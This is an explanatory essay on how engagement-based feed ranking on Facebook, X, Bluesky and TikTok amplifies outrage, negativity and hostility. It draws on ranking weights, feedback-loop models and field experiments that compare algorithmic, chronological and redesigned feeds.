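A platform can change which action's bias dominates by changing its weights, even if users behave as before. In early 2018, Facebook gave an angry reaction the weight of five likes, and by 2020 it had cut that weight to zero. Suppose a post can expect 100 likes and 20 angry reactions, or 200 points under the 2018 weights. Rathje and colleagues found that each word naming the rival party was associated with 2.19 times as many angry reactions. If one such word had that effect and left likes unchanged, adding it would raise the post to 319 points under the 2018 weights. Under the 2020 weights, the post would have 100 points with or without the word.

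According to D'Ignazi and colleagues, Facebook's 2018 redesign gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers and small pages. They see this as a move toward the two settings that made clicks more extreme in their simulations.

In 2023, Twitter published the weights its algorithm gave to different kinds of engagement. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Twitter soon edited the file, and a table reproduced by PostEverywhere, a social media software vendor, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with.

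John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code that X released in January 2026 "redacted" because it left out so much (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). On August 13, X added the weights it uses in its live system, according to Antipov's Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Social Media Today lists the main weights. The most recent figures, from early December, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. A dash marks weights that these sources don't give.

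| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply to a mutual's post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 | −56 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | – |

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so some users were wrong to conclude from the August figures that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. A 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.023 points, while a 3% chance of a like adds 0.015. But a large weight on a rare action also gives a lot of influence to the few people who take it, and to their biases.

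Suppose a provocative phrase lowers the chance of a like from 3% to 2.7% and raises the chance of a reply from 0.25% to 0.30%. The phrase raises the post's score only if a reply carries more than six times the weight of a like. With the 2023 weights, it adds about 0.005 points to the score. With the August 2026 weights, it adds 0.001 for a post from a stranger and 0.0085 for one from a mutual follow.

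By December, X had also built labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X's description says that a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies. With the December like weight, the provocative phrase would then lower the post's score by about 0.002 points. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. Another rule, which X has built but not turned on, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if the posts get more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity", so the company apparently treats the mix of reactions as a clue to what they mean.

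### Which tilts are common, and what would reduce them

Experiments that count every participant equally can rule out heavy users as the explanation for an average effect. By that test, the tendency to click items near the top of a list looks widely shared. In the first experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, where each participant chose only once per topic, moving an article up one place made it about 9% more likely to get a click. Curiosity about the comments under a shocking post also appeared when an experiment counted people equally. So did willingness to share moral-emotional messages, though strong partisans were more willing than others. As with the Upworthy totals, counting people equally still can't show that most people have a bias.

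The evidence that attacks on the other party spread well comes mostly from share totals, which heavy users can skew much more easily. Hostile replies are the clearest candidate for a bias that comes from a few people, because few people reply and some of them are consistently rude. But more people may be open to hostility than write or share hostile posts, since many users in the Twitter audit accepted attacks on the party they oppose when asked privately.

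Negative headlines fall somewhere in between. Far more people click than reply, but the effect of negative wording varied between news sites, and lasting differences between users suggest that some people are much more drawn to bad news than others.

If a tilt comes from a few people, a platform can reduce it by limiting how much each account adds to the pooled record. In the example with 30 heavy users, counting at most five actions per person lowers the encoded tilt from 76% to 13%, and counting only one lowers it to 3%. The platform could still use a heavy user's full history for that user's own feed. The main weakness is that someone with many accounts can get around the limit.

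A limit does not reduce a tilt that everyone shares. If all 1,000 people had a tilt of 0.2, the total would have a tilt of 0.2 however the platform counted them. Reducing that tilt requires a different signal, such as what people say they would ideally like to read. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, recommendations based on those answers got fewer clicks, but people were more willing to pay for the service.

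## How a small shared bias builds up over repeated rounds

A bias that most users share can be too small to notice in one day's feed and still change the feed a lot over time if each round of ranking starts from the results of the last. The arithmetic is the same as in natural selection, where a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly faster makes up a larger share of each new generation.

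Let p be the share of posts with some feature, such as an insult, and let a be their advantage, meaning how much faster they multiply than other posts in each round. After t rounds, the odds that a post has the feature are

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = (1 + a)ᵗ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Suppose 10% of posts initially contain an insult, which makes the odds 1 to 9, or about 0.11. If posts with insults have a 12% advantage in each round, 20 rounds multiply the odds by 1.12²⁰, or about 9.6. The odds are then 1.07, so 52% of posts contain an insult. With a 2.3% advantage, the same change takes about 100 rounds.

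| Rounds | Share with a 12% advantage | Share with a 2.3% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 12% |
| 20 | 52% | 15% |
| 40 | 91% | 22% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 52% |

Random pushes of the same size move the odds much less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each round multiplies the odds by 1.12 or divides them by 1.12. Most of the pushes cancel, so the typical net movement after t rounds is only √t steps. After 20 rounds, the share would typically be between 6% and 16%. Random pushes would need about 400 rounds to move the odds as far as a steady 12% advantage moves them in 20.

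This calculation assumes that each round's luck is independent of the last. Early luck can compound, as it did in the music-download experiment, but it helps insulting posts in some cases and polite ones in others.

### Why a sharing ratio isn't an advantage per round

The two advantages in the table resemble published estimates for moral-emotional words (13% more shares per word) and negative words (2.3% more clicks). But those estimates don't fit directly into the formula, because they describe how people respond to a post, not how much more of that content appears in the next round.

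The ranking formula changes the size of the advantage. Suppose predicted shares supply a quarter of a typical post's score, and the feed gives posts space in proportion to their scores. A post that gets 12% more shares then gets only 3% more space, and its kind of content takes 77 rounds instead of 20 to reach 52% of the feed. Ranking can also enlarge the advantage when many posts have nearly equal scores.

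The advantage also has to carry over from one round to the next. If authors write the same mix of posts every morning, and 10% of them contain insults, a 12% advantage raises the share in the feed to about 11%, and it stays there. The share keeps growing only if today's responses change tomorrow's ranking model, what authors write or how readers react.

### Retraining on the feed's own results

Platforms retrain their models on users' responses to posts that earlier versions of the models chose. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes this loop mathematically. In the simplest case, the average response to an item is

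response = αf* + βf

Here f* is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the model, and f is the model's current prediction. The prediction affects the response because a platform shows a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it. The coefficients α and β are the strengths of the influence of f* and f, respectively. Retraining replaces the prediction with the observed response, and if β is between 0 and 1, the predictions settle at αf*/(1 − β).

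Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so the model's own influence dominates. An error in the first model shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than 10% of it remains after 22 rounds. The contribution of f* grows. If the first model predicts zero for everything, that contribution is 0.1f* after one round and 0.19f* after two, and it approaches f*, ten times its first-round size.

In Hardt's example, f* is the quality of a video, but the mathematics would also apply to a shared bias, because people bring it to every round whatever the model predicts. If f* contains both a post's worth and the appeal of its insults, retraining multiplies both by ten. The effect of the insults grows, but the order of the posts stays the same because the effect of worth grows by the same factor.

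The effect of bias on predictions grows relative to the effect of worth only if the model influences responses to biased content more strongly than responses to other content. Hardt's general version allows for this. If β were 0.95 for insulting posts and 0.90 for others, the predictions for insulting posts would end up twice as high as they would if β were 0.90 for all posts. If β is above 1, predictions grow without limit unless engineers penalize large predictions or rescale them after each round.

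Most simulations of retraining have studied popularity rather than emotional content. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the average popularity of recommended items rose over successive rounds with every algorithm tested. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) found less uniform results with data from online retail and music streaming. Depending on the model and the market, wider use of recommendations could make each person's choices more varied, while overall demand often became more concentrated on popular items.

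*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) simulated the effect of a negativity bias, using data on French political Twitter from autumn 2021. The simulated users were more likely to stop and read negative messages than others. A model that learned to predict shares then ranked their feeds for a month. With one version of this model, users saw 26% more negative content on average than in a chronological feed.

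In separate runs on artificial networks, users saw extra negative content whenever they had any negativity bias, and the amount hardly depended on how strong the bias was. Sorting probably explains this, because a model that ranks by predicted shares puts the message more likely to be shared first, however small the difference in likelihood. But the 26% comes from a version whose only inputs concerned sentiment, so it had little else to sort by. A real system also uses a post's topic, its author and the user's history, which can outweigh a small difference in tone.

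### Authors who learn what gets rewarded

In the French simulation, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most retweeted 1% as in the whole population. Real users may notice such rewards and change what they write.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings and the others about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger. A trained classifier identified which tweets expressed outrage. If a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares one day, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for how much the user tweeted, their recent outrage and the feedback on their other tweets.

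This response is small for a doubling of feedback. If outrage rises in proportion to feedback, the 13% increase in shares associated with a moral-emotional word would produce about 0.3% more outrage the next day. Even if every daily increase lasted, which the study doesn't establish, a 0.3% advantage would take about two years to raise a proportion from 10% to 52%. Users with large followings may change faster, since their feedback can rise by much more than 100%.

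The response for negative language in general was smaller than the response for outrage among people who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, and undetectable among those who had tweeted about United. Authors may therefore learn from rewards to express outrage without becoming more negative overall.

The Twitter data can't establish cause, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes on average, and participants chose them more often over time. This shows that likes can teach people to post outrage. However, the researchers had paid participants to collect as many likes as possible, so people who post for other reasons may respond less.

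Researchers have found similar learning for posts in general. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports that models of reward learning, developed to explain animal behavior, fit how people posted in four large datasets. In an experiment, varying the rate of likes also changed how quickly people posted.

### Audiences who learn what seems normal

In the outrage experiments, the feed affected people before they had received any likes. Participants favored a tweet expressing outrage for their first post by about 5 to 1 when three-quarters of the tweets in the feed expressed outrage, but favored a neutral one by 1.7 to 1 when all the tweets were neutral. People evidently used the feed to judge what their audience would welcome.

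A ranked feed can distort people's judgment of what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 people in a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement increased the share of political posts that were moral, emotional and favorable to the reader's own side. Readers then overestimated how normal such posts were, which helped explain why they intended to post more of them. However, the effect carries into another round only if readers act on that intention and their posts change what other people think is normal.

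A "bridging" feed, which favors posts that appeal to both political sides, reduced this content but made readers underestimate how common some of it was, so showing less outrage doesn't necessarily give people an accurate picture of the norm.

Readers can also misjudge the posts they do see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they posted, then asked other people to judge the same messages. The observers consistently perceived more outrage than the posters reported feeling. A reader could therefore overestimate outrage even if the feed were a fair sample of posts.

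Ranking posts by one group's reactions can also affect another group's beliefs. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, and 1,000 others then saw feeds of three posts. Of the five rankings tested, the one that showed readers posts approved by people on their own political side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. The experiment ran for only one round, from voters to readers, so it doesn't show whether the effect would grow if the readers then voted.

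Growth in bias over time is harder to interpret on a live platform. Northwestern University (2026) reports that an engagement-based feed on Bluesky amplified moral, emotional and toxic political content more after an election than before it, but the election may have changed what people posted and wanted to read.

### Passing judgements from one group to the next

Laboratory experiments can control what carries over between rounds. In Hardy, Thompson and colleagues' *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (2023), participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which color was more common. They earned money for correct answers. Some also got a bonus for every dot of one color, whatever they answered. This bonus gave them no reason to misreport, but it made them slightly more likely to see the color they hoped for as the more common one.

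The first experiment had 2,400 participants in 40 separate populations, ten for each of four conditions. Each population went through eight waves of new people. In half of the populations, everyone worked alone. In the other half, people saw how many of the eight participants in the previous wave had chosen each color.

With the bonus, people working alone chose the rewarded color 56.2% of the time, while those who saw others' judgements chose it 61.8% of the time. An unbiased person would have chosen it half the time. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%, so passing judgements along amplified the real evidence as well as the bias, as retraining does in Hardt's model.

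Hardy and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that this compounding levels off before everyone gives the biased answer. A simpler calculation shows why. If each person has a lean of 6.2 points of their own and picks up 47% of the previous wave's lean, the total lean approaches 6.2/(1 − 0.47), or about 11.7 points, close to the 11.8 in the experiment. Most of the increase comes in the first few waves, because each increase is less than half the previous one.

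The researchers then tested whether a method they call resampling could reduce the amplification. A program estimated each participant's bias from their answers. It gave more weight to judgements that were rarer in that participant's network than in the wider population, then drew a new sample to show to the next wave. A participant in that wave might then see that six of eight people had chosen green, rather than seven of eight.

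| Judgements favoring the rewarded color | Alone | Seeing others' judgements | Seeing resampled judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 56.2% | 61.8% | – |
| Experiment 2: everyone in a network rewarded for the same color | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Experiment 3: more biased people's judgements shown more often | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Resampling removed most of the extra bias without a detectable loss of accuracy. It also worked when the most biased people had the most influence, as hostile heavy users might on a real platform. But half of the networks had a bonus for blue and half for green, so the population as a whole was balanced. Resampling can correct a bias that differs between groups, but not one that all of them share, because a sample that matches the population would have the same bias.

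### Training an AI on slightly biased people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, put an AI system in the middle of the chain. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65.33% of new groups as more sad.

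The model amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. The researchers retrained it on correct answers after switching 3% of them to "more sad", and its bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with the same 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points. Random answers contain no information about the faces, so the model can match the most answers, 53%, by always giving the slightly more common one.

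The model had to output one answer for each group of faces. If it had output a 53% probability of "more sad", it would have reproduced the bias without increasing it. A ranking system predicts probabilities, but it can still increase a small bias when it selects which posts to show.

A new group of 50 people then made the same judgements and saw the model's answer after each of their own. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, they chose it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.44% in the last block of trials. These percentages are based on the first answer each person gave, before the model's answer appeared, so people weren't simply copying it.

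A chain of only people didn't amplify the bias. The second group, who had seen the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the first group's rate. People who then saw the second group's answers showed no reliable increase over their own starting point.

This seems to conflict with the dot experiment, in which people did amplify one another's bias. One likely reason is that participants judging dots saw the total from eight people, which is less noisy than the single answers shown to participants judging faces. The bonus also gave each new participant in the dot experiment a reason to be biased, whereas people who judged faces without the AI became less biased with practice.

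Participants who disagreed with the AI were also more likely to change their answer if they knew it was an AI. They did so 33% of the time, compared with 17% when the researchers had told them it was a person. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they didn't retrain the model on the newly biased participants' answers, so their experiment shows only one round of the loop.

### What happens when the advantage shrinks

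The selection formula assumes that a kind of content keeps the same advantage however common it becomes. Suppose instead that insulting posts have a 12% advantage when they make up 10% of the feed, and that this advantage falls in a straight line to zero when they reach 40%:

a = 0.12 × (0.40 − p)/0.30

| Rounds | Share with a constant 12% advantage | Share when the advantage shrinks |
|---|---|---|
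| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% |
| 20 | 52% | 32% |
| 40 | 91% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40% |

The two cases look similar for the first ten rounds, so early growth is a poor predictor of a feed's final mix. If the advantage started at 2.3% and also fell to zero at a share of 40%, the feed would reach the same final mix more slowly.

Limited supply is one reason an advantage can shrink. If a feed shows 100 of 300 candidate posts, and 30 of the candidates contain an insult, insulting posts can fill at most 30% of the feed. Authors who respond to rewards could raise this limit by writing more insulting posts.

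In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the share of videos matching a user's interests rose early and then leveled off. They programmed bots to like and rewatch videos about gaming, food or both, and to follow the people who made them. TikTok usually began to show many more matching videos within the first 200 videos. Over runs of about a week, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming bots and 52% for food bots. After the initial rise, a gaming bot's next video was about gaming 68% of the time if the previous one had been, and 67% if it hadn't, so one more response to a gaming video had little effect on what TikTok showed next.

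Boredom didn't affect these bots, so it can't explain why the feed stopped short of 100%. Baumann and colleagues suggest that TikTok deliberately keeps some variety, and that the supply of suitable videos affects how strongly it promotes each topic. They are unsure whether the share would stay level for longer than a week. The bots also had individual interests rather than a bias shared by all users, so the percentages don't measure how much outrage or negativity a feed would contain.

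People, unlike bots, can tire of what they see, and posts with too much moral language can lose engagement. But experience doesn't always weaken a bias. People who judged faces alone became less biased, answering "more sad" 56.7% of the time in their first block of trials and 51.9% after that. Those who saw the AI's answers became more biased, as the football bettors did.

Whether people tire of outrage is still uncertain. Feeling outraged may be exhausting, but Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues point out that people could keep expressing outrage online after the feeling has faded. In that case, exhaustion would not reduce the supply of outraged posts.

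Rewards can also lose their effect on authors. In the Twitter study, people expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets got more feedback than in the previous week. An author who has come to expect the extra likes is no longer surprised by them. Feedback also had a weaker effect on people with a longer history on Twitter, which fits the idea that they had already learned what their audience rewards.

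An advantage could instead grow as content becomes common, because people copy what seems normal. Feedback had less effect on Twitter users in more politically extreme networks, but those users expressed more outrage to begin with, even after the researchers accounted for the users' own politics. These users may have learned from their networks that outrage was normal, or outraged people may have chosen to follow more extreme accounts.

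## What changes when the ranking changes

If engagement signals carry people's shared biases into feeds, replacing engagement-based ranking should change what people see. It might also change how much they use a platform or how they feel about political opponents. Researchers have measured all three effects on live platforms and have often found one without the others.

### An engagement feed built for an experiment

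Experiments on commercial feeds can't separate engagement from a company's other ranking rules. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed for its users, so researchers can write the ranking themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment around the US presidential election of November 2024. The researchers recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds.

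The engagement-based feed drew on the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day or week, and favored those similar to posts the participant had engaged with before. The chronological feed drew recent posts from all of Bluesky, not just from followed accounts, so it was closer to a cross-section of what people were posting than the usual baseline is.

The remaining feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking but lowered political posts that were likely to be toxic or came from "super posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours (roughly the most active 1%). It also raised political posts that made constructive arguments.

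The engagement-based feed showed more moral, emotional and toxic content than the chronological one, with the largest increases in moral outrage and political content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports these increases as about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The second figure probably refers to outrage, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase for political posts after the election.

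The election may not be the only reason the effect was larger afterwards. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, partly because people were leaving X. In a sample of 2,862 active accounts, those opened from September onward expressed slightly more outrage than older ones. The pool of posts available for ranking had therefore changed by the end of the experiment.

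Posts from outside a participant's network were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts they followed. At the peak, 15.8% of the outside posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of the others. Brady, Doyle and colleagues conclude that platform-wide popularity amplified toxicity more than the participant's own history did. This fits the idea that engagement totals reflect the biases of the wider crowd or its most active members. But people choose whom to follow, so posts from their own networks might have been less toxic under any ranking.

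### Limiting the most extreme users

The diversified feed showed less toxic content and less outrage than the engagement-based feed, both before and after the election. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The feed penalized toxic posts and the most active users while promoting constructive posts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from penalizing those users.

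The diversified feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, even though the researchers had designed it to promote them. According to the peer review file for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions*, about 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, typically by making a reasoned argument and then condemning someone. The engagement-based feed promoted these posts. Super posters contributed a disproportionate share of toxic posts, but they also wrote more constructively than other users on average, so a penalty for frequent posting removes some constructive political posts along with toxic ones.

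### Whether the change in content was built in

Before the researchers had collected any data, one referee objected that measuring what each feed showed "sounds almost like a manipulation check". A manipulation check tests whether an experiment delivered its treatment as intended, such as by confirming that patients took their pills. The referee argued that if the diversified feed failed to reduce hostile content, the researchers should simply adjust it and try again. The referee added that the Facebook experiments of 2020 had already compared ranked and chronological feeds.

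The researchers replied that earlier studies had measured narrower categories, such as toxicity and anger, and not the wider range of moral, emotional and group-related content. They offered to make exposure a secondary outcome if the editor preferred.

The objection is convincing for the diversified feed, whose formula subtracts points from toxic political posts. It is much weaker for the engagement-based feed, whose ranking has no term for outrage or toxicity. That feed showed more outrage because the posts people engaged with contained more of it. An increase was not a surprise, though, because in the researchers' pilot, 4.3% of the top posts in a simulated engagement feed were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts.

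The result is also limited as evidence about commercial feeds, because the experimental ranking had none of the quality scores that large platforms add and Bluesky's users lean left. The experiment shows the effect of ranking by engagement alone, which a company may strengthen or offset.

### Perceptions changed but behavior did not

Compared with people who had the chronological feed, people with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They were also worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the published accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, and Brady suggests this was because they had seen others push back against such posts. However, Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that they thought their network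 was more tolerant than it was.

The feeds made no detectable difference to what participants posted, liked or shared, but engagement with hostile or moralized posts was rare, so the estimates are imprecise. For most kinds of content, the data rule out only very large changes in the likelihood of engaging, such as falls of 50–70% or rises of 100–175%. In the earlier study of Twitter users, doubling the feedback on outraged tweets raised later outrage by 2–3%, and this experiment could not have detected an effect that small.

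Participants also logged in equally often whichever feed they had. Brady, Doyle and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms can reduce divisive content without losing activity. But the researchers required participants to log in twice a day, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often people would have returned by choice.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial ranking in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic "For You" feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately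 measure the effects of switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. "N.s." again marks estimates not significantly different from zero.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (n.s.) |
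| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |

People who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

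Gauthier and colleagues use the accounts people followed to explain why turning the algorithm on and turning it off had different effects. Participants new to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps following the accounts they found through it, so much of its influence remains. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control over what they see.

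To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed had received an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed 27% more posts by political activists, 22% more by entertainment accounts and 58% fewer by news organizations. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common.

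The conservative shift is weak evidence of a bias that most people share. The researchers didn't measure whether the promoted posts were angrier or more hostile, though the audit of Twitter's ranking earlier that year found more anger and hostility. The slant could come from a very active group of users, from the style of conservative activists or from choices the company made. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the platform owner's preferences. But ownership can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

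### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics working with Meta ran a larger test during the 2020 US election. It included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and ran from October through December (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers gave some users a chronological feed and left the rest with the default ranking. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms.

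The chronological feed increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, as noted earlier, but it reduced uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. It also showed more political content than Facebook's ranking did. Facebook's demotion of unreliable sources may therefore have offset a tendency for engagement ranking to promote untrustworthy content, but not a tendency to promote incivility.

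The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, political knowledge or turnout. Other experiments from the same collaboration removed reshared posts or showed less content from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues note that these did not change polarization either.

These results agree with what happened on X when researchers switched the algorithm off. But Facebook's ranking could have influenced participants' politics before the experiment began, because they had all used it already. If it had led them to follow certain people and pages, a few months of chronological posts would not have undone that. For the same reason, the Meta experiment had no group equivalent to the X users who switched the algorithm on.

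### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching an entire algorithm on or off changes many things at once. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of certain posts. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. It then moved these posts up or down the feed.

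ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part in the study during the 2024 campaign, in the weeks after someone tried to kill Trump and Joe Biden withdrew. After ten days, affective polarization had changed by about 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100.

This is the clearest evidence that seeing more or fewer hostile posts affects how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The change in hostile content was also deliberate, and may be larger than the difference between X's normal ranking and a chronological feed.

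### Five alternatives to the default feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether other rankings could reduce polarization over a longer period. Stray and colleagues selected three rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these five rankings to the feeds of most of the 9,386 participants.

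| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
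| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. This included the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties, which shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the drop reverses about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own. Support for political violence, empathy for the other party and knowledge of the news did not change.

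The small effect on polarization could be a false positive, since polarization was one of ten main outcomes. Even if none of them had really changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Two findings suggest the effect is real. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect is similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. But the five rankings share a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

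The drop is compatible with the experiment that found no effect when X users switched to the algorithm. Its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 0.03. The experiments also used different comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, while Stray and colleagues compared it with feeds designed to reduce hostility.

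The effect could be larger if a company changed its ranking for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Makin reports in Scientific American that the tool from the *Science* study also works only in browsers. A change for all users would reach phones and might also lead politicians and journalists to write differently, though neither experiment tested this.

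### Whether the pressure runs one way

The comparisons with chronological feeds agree about hostility more than about anything else.

| Ranked feed | Showed more | Showed less |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, built by researchers, 2024 | Outrage, toxic posts, politics | Constructive posts (before the election only) |
| X, 2023 | Entertainment, political activists, politics in general | News organizations |
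| Facebook, 2020 | Uncivil posts | Politics, untrustworthy sources |

Bluesky's experimental feed and Facebook's ranking both showed more hostile or uncivil posts than chronological feeds, and the Twitter audit found more attacks on the other party. Researchers defined hostility differently in each case, and the chronological feeds also differed, so the sizes of the increases aren't comparable. Still, the increases appeared across different companies and years, as we would expect from a common bias.

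X and the Bluesky feed showed more political content, while Facebook showed less. Even on X, entertainment accounts gained 9.1 percentage points of the feed, compared with 3.9 for political content. Ranking by engagement may therefore increase entertainment, such as jokes and celebrity posts, more than politics.

Facebook's treatment of untrustworthy sources shows that a company can offset some of the pressure from engagement. Companies can also change their ranking quickly, as X did in 2026 when it changed how it predicts replies to reduce ragebait.

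### Engagement, advertising and long-term use

Rankings with less hostile content do not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative rankings reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes a day on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. The exception on X was Diverse Approval, which reduced use.

The fall on Facebook fits the earlier finding that people spent 9% less time there when researchers hid toxic posts. The increase on X suggests that its default ranking was not maximizing time spent. One possible reason is that X gave a large weight to predicted replies, which can increase replies while making the rest of the feed less worth reading.

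Advertising gives companies a reason to keep people scrolling, because they can show more ads during a longer visit. When researchers hid toxic posts, Facebook served users 27% fewer ads. Advertisers could give companies a reason to reduce hostile posts if they refused to appear next to them or paid less to do so. But none of these experiments recorded advertising prices, so they can't show whether a less hostile feed would lose money overall.

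A company might also accept less engagement now if it expected people to keep using the platform for longer. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that people have begun to use social media less than the year before, and that the focus on short-term engagement is starting to bring diminishing returns. This is plausible and fits the model in which overly moreish content eventually drives users away. But use could be falling for many other reasons, and the Bluesky experiment was too short to test the idea.

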